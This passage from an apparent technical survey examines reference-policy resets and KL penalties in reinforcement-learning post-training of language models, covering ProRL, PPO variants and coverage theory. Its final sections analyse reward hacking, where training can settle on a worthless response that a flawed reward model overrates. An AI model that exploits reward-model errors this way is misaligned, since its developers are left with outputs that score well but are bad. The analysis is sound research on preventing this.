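The guarantee gives little guidance on how to optimise a clipped objective. PPO-Lite's general theorem assumes that some procedure comes close enough to the maximum in every round. A second theorem counts gradient steps, but it requires clipping limits at least as wide as 1/148 and 148. The ratios never reach these limits, so the algorithm is then the same as PPO-NoClip. The theorem also uses raw rewards in the clipped objective. With advantages, subtracting a baseline changes the sign of some terms and therefore which limit applies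 to them. Whether clipping can preserve coverage without a KL penalty remains an open question.

### Reference resets in training

Several developers were already resetting the reference before this theory appeared. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trains on checkable rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that its developers found that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore periodically copies a recent policy into the reference and restarts the optimiser. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same technique for long training runs on reasoning, and reports that a KL penalty maintained entropy more reliably than DAPO's techniques and changes to the sampling temperature did.

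This stall is almost the opposite of coverage collapse, because a strong fixed penalty stops training at the optimum of the penalised objective. ProRL's results support the claim that resets let a strongly penalised policy keep improving. They don't show that a weak penalty makes the best responses disappear, which would require measuring how often the policy produces them during training. ProRL also resets the optimiser along with the reference policy, so some of the benefit might come from the optimiser reset.

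How often to reset the reference is a separate choice from how many gradient steps to take per batch. ProRL trains on many batches between resets. The theory also allows this, since a version of PPO-NoClip that samples new responses for every gradient step has similar guarantees. Coverage depends on how much training takes place before the reference changes.

Resetting the reference after every gradient step removes the effect of the KL penalty. The KL divergence from the reference has zero gradient when the policy equals the reference, so the penalty doesn't change the first step after a reset. If every step follows a reset, the method is plain REINFORCE, and the lower bound applies.

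A few steps are only slightly better. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* notes that one to four gradient steps per inner loop is common practice. After four exact steps of size 1 in the three-response example, C's probability is 0.067, below the first round's target of 0.109. The remaining KL error is about 0.01, roughly 80,000 times the tolerance. The tolerance is only a sufficient condition, and in the paper's simulation 10 steps per reset beat 100, so real training probably doesn't need to be nearly that accurate. But the theorem doesn't cover recipes with so few steps, and their success is not evidence for it.

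The theory also leaves out other features of language-model training. Except for PPO-Lite's, the guarantees in the table assume a softmax policy whose scores are linear in fixed features and a reward that is linear in the same features. They also treat a whole response as one action. The ratios of whole responses can be very large, and a modest penalty may not keep them within the range the proofs need. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* leaves long responses and tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work.

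### Resets when the reward is wrong

Every theorem in this framework takes the reward as given. The "best response" is the one with the highest score, and a coverage-preserving algorithm reliably finds it. If a reward model wrongly gives a bad response the highest score, the algorithm reliably finds that bad response.

Suppose the top-scoring response in the lower-bound construction is actually worthless and the second-highest-scoring one is good. Plain gradient ascent would settle on the good response and almost never produce the worthless one, whereas a policy trained with resets would end up producing the worthless one most of the time. Coverage collapse would have protected the developer by accident. Developers can't rely on this protection, because the same dynamics also favour a common response that the reward model overrates.

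If each round is solved exactly, the rounds compound, so $k$ rounds with penalty strength $\beta$ and a reference reset between rounds should over-optimise a reward model as much as a fixed penalty of strength $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this with a learned reward model. The reward model's scores matched the prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower $\beta$.

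The equivalence assumes that every round reaches its optimum, so it can't explain the difference. The paper therefore looks for an explanation in the optimisation dynamics. Policies with equal scores can differ in how much of the score comes from the reward model's errors, and a strong penalty may lead training to solutions that depend less on those errors. This is encouraging for RLHF, but the number of safe resets is still limited because the reward model's errors compound from round to round.

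When the reward is a preference model's win rate against the latest policy, it changes whenever the policy does. The theorem requires a fixed reward, so it no longer applies. If the preferences are cyclic, the policy may circle instead of converging.

DeepSeekMath resets the reference when it retrains the reward model, which seems a sensible compromise. Training the reward model on judgments of the latest policy's responses, whether from people or a checker, makes its scores near that policy better supported, so moving the reference there is less risky. A reset without new judgments gives the policy the same freedom to move without making the reward model more reliable.
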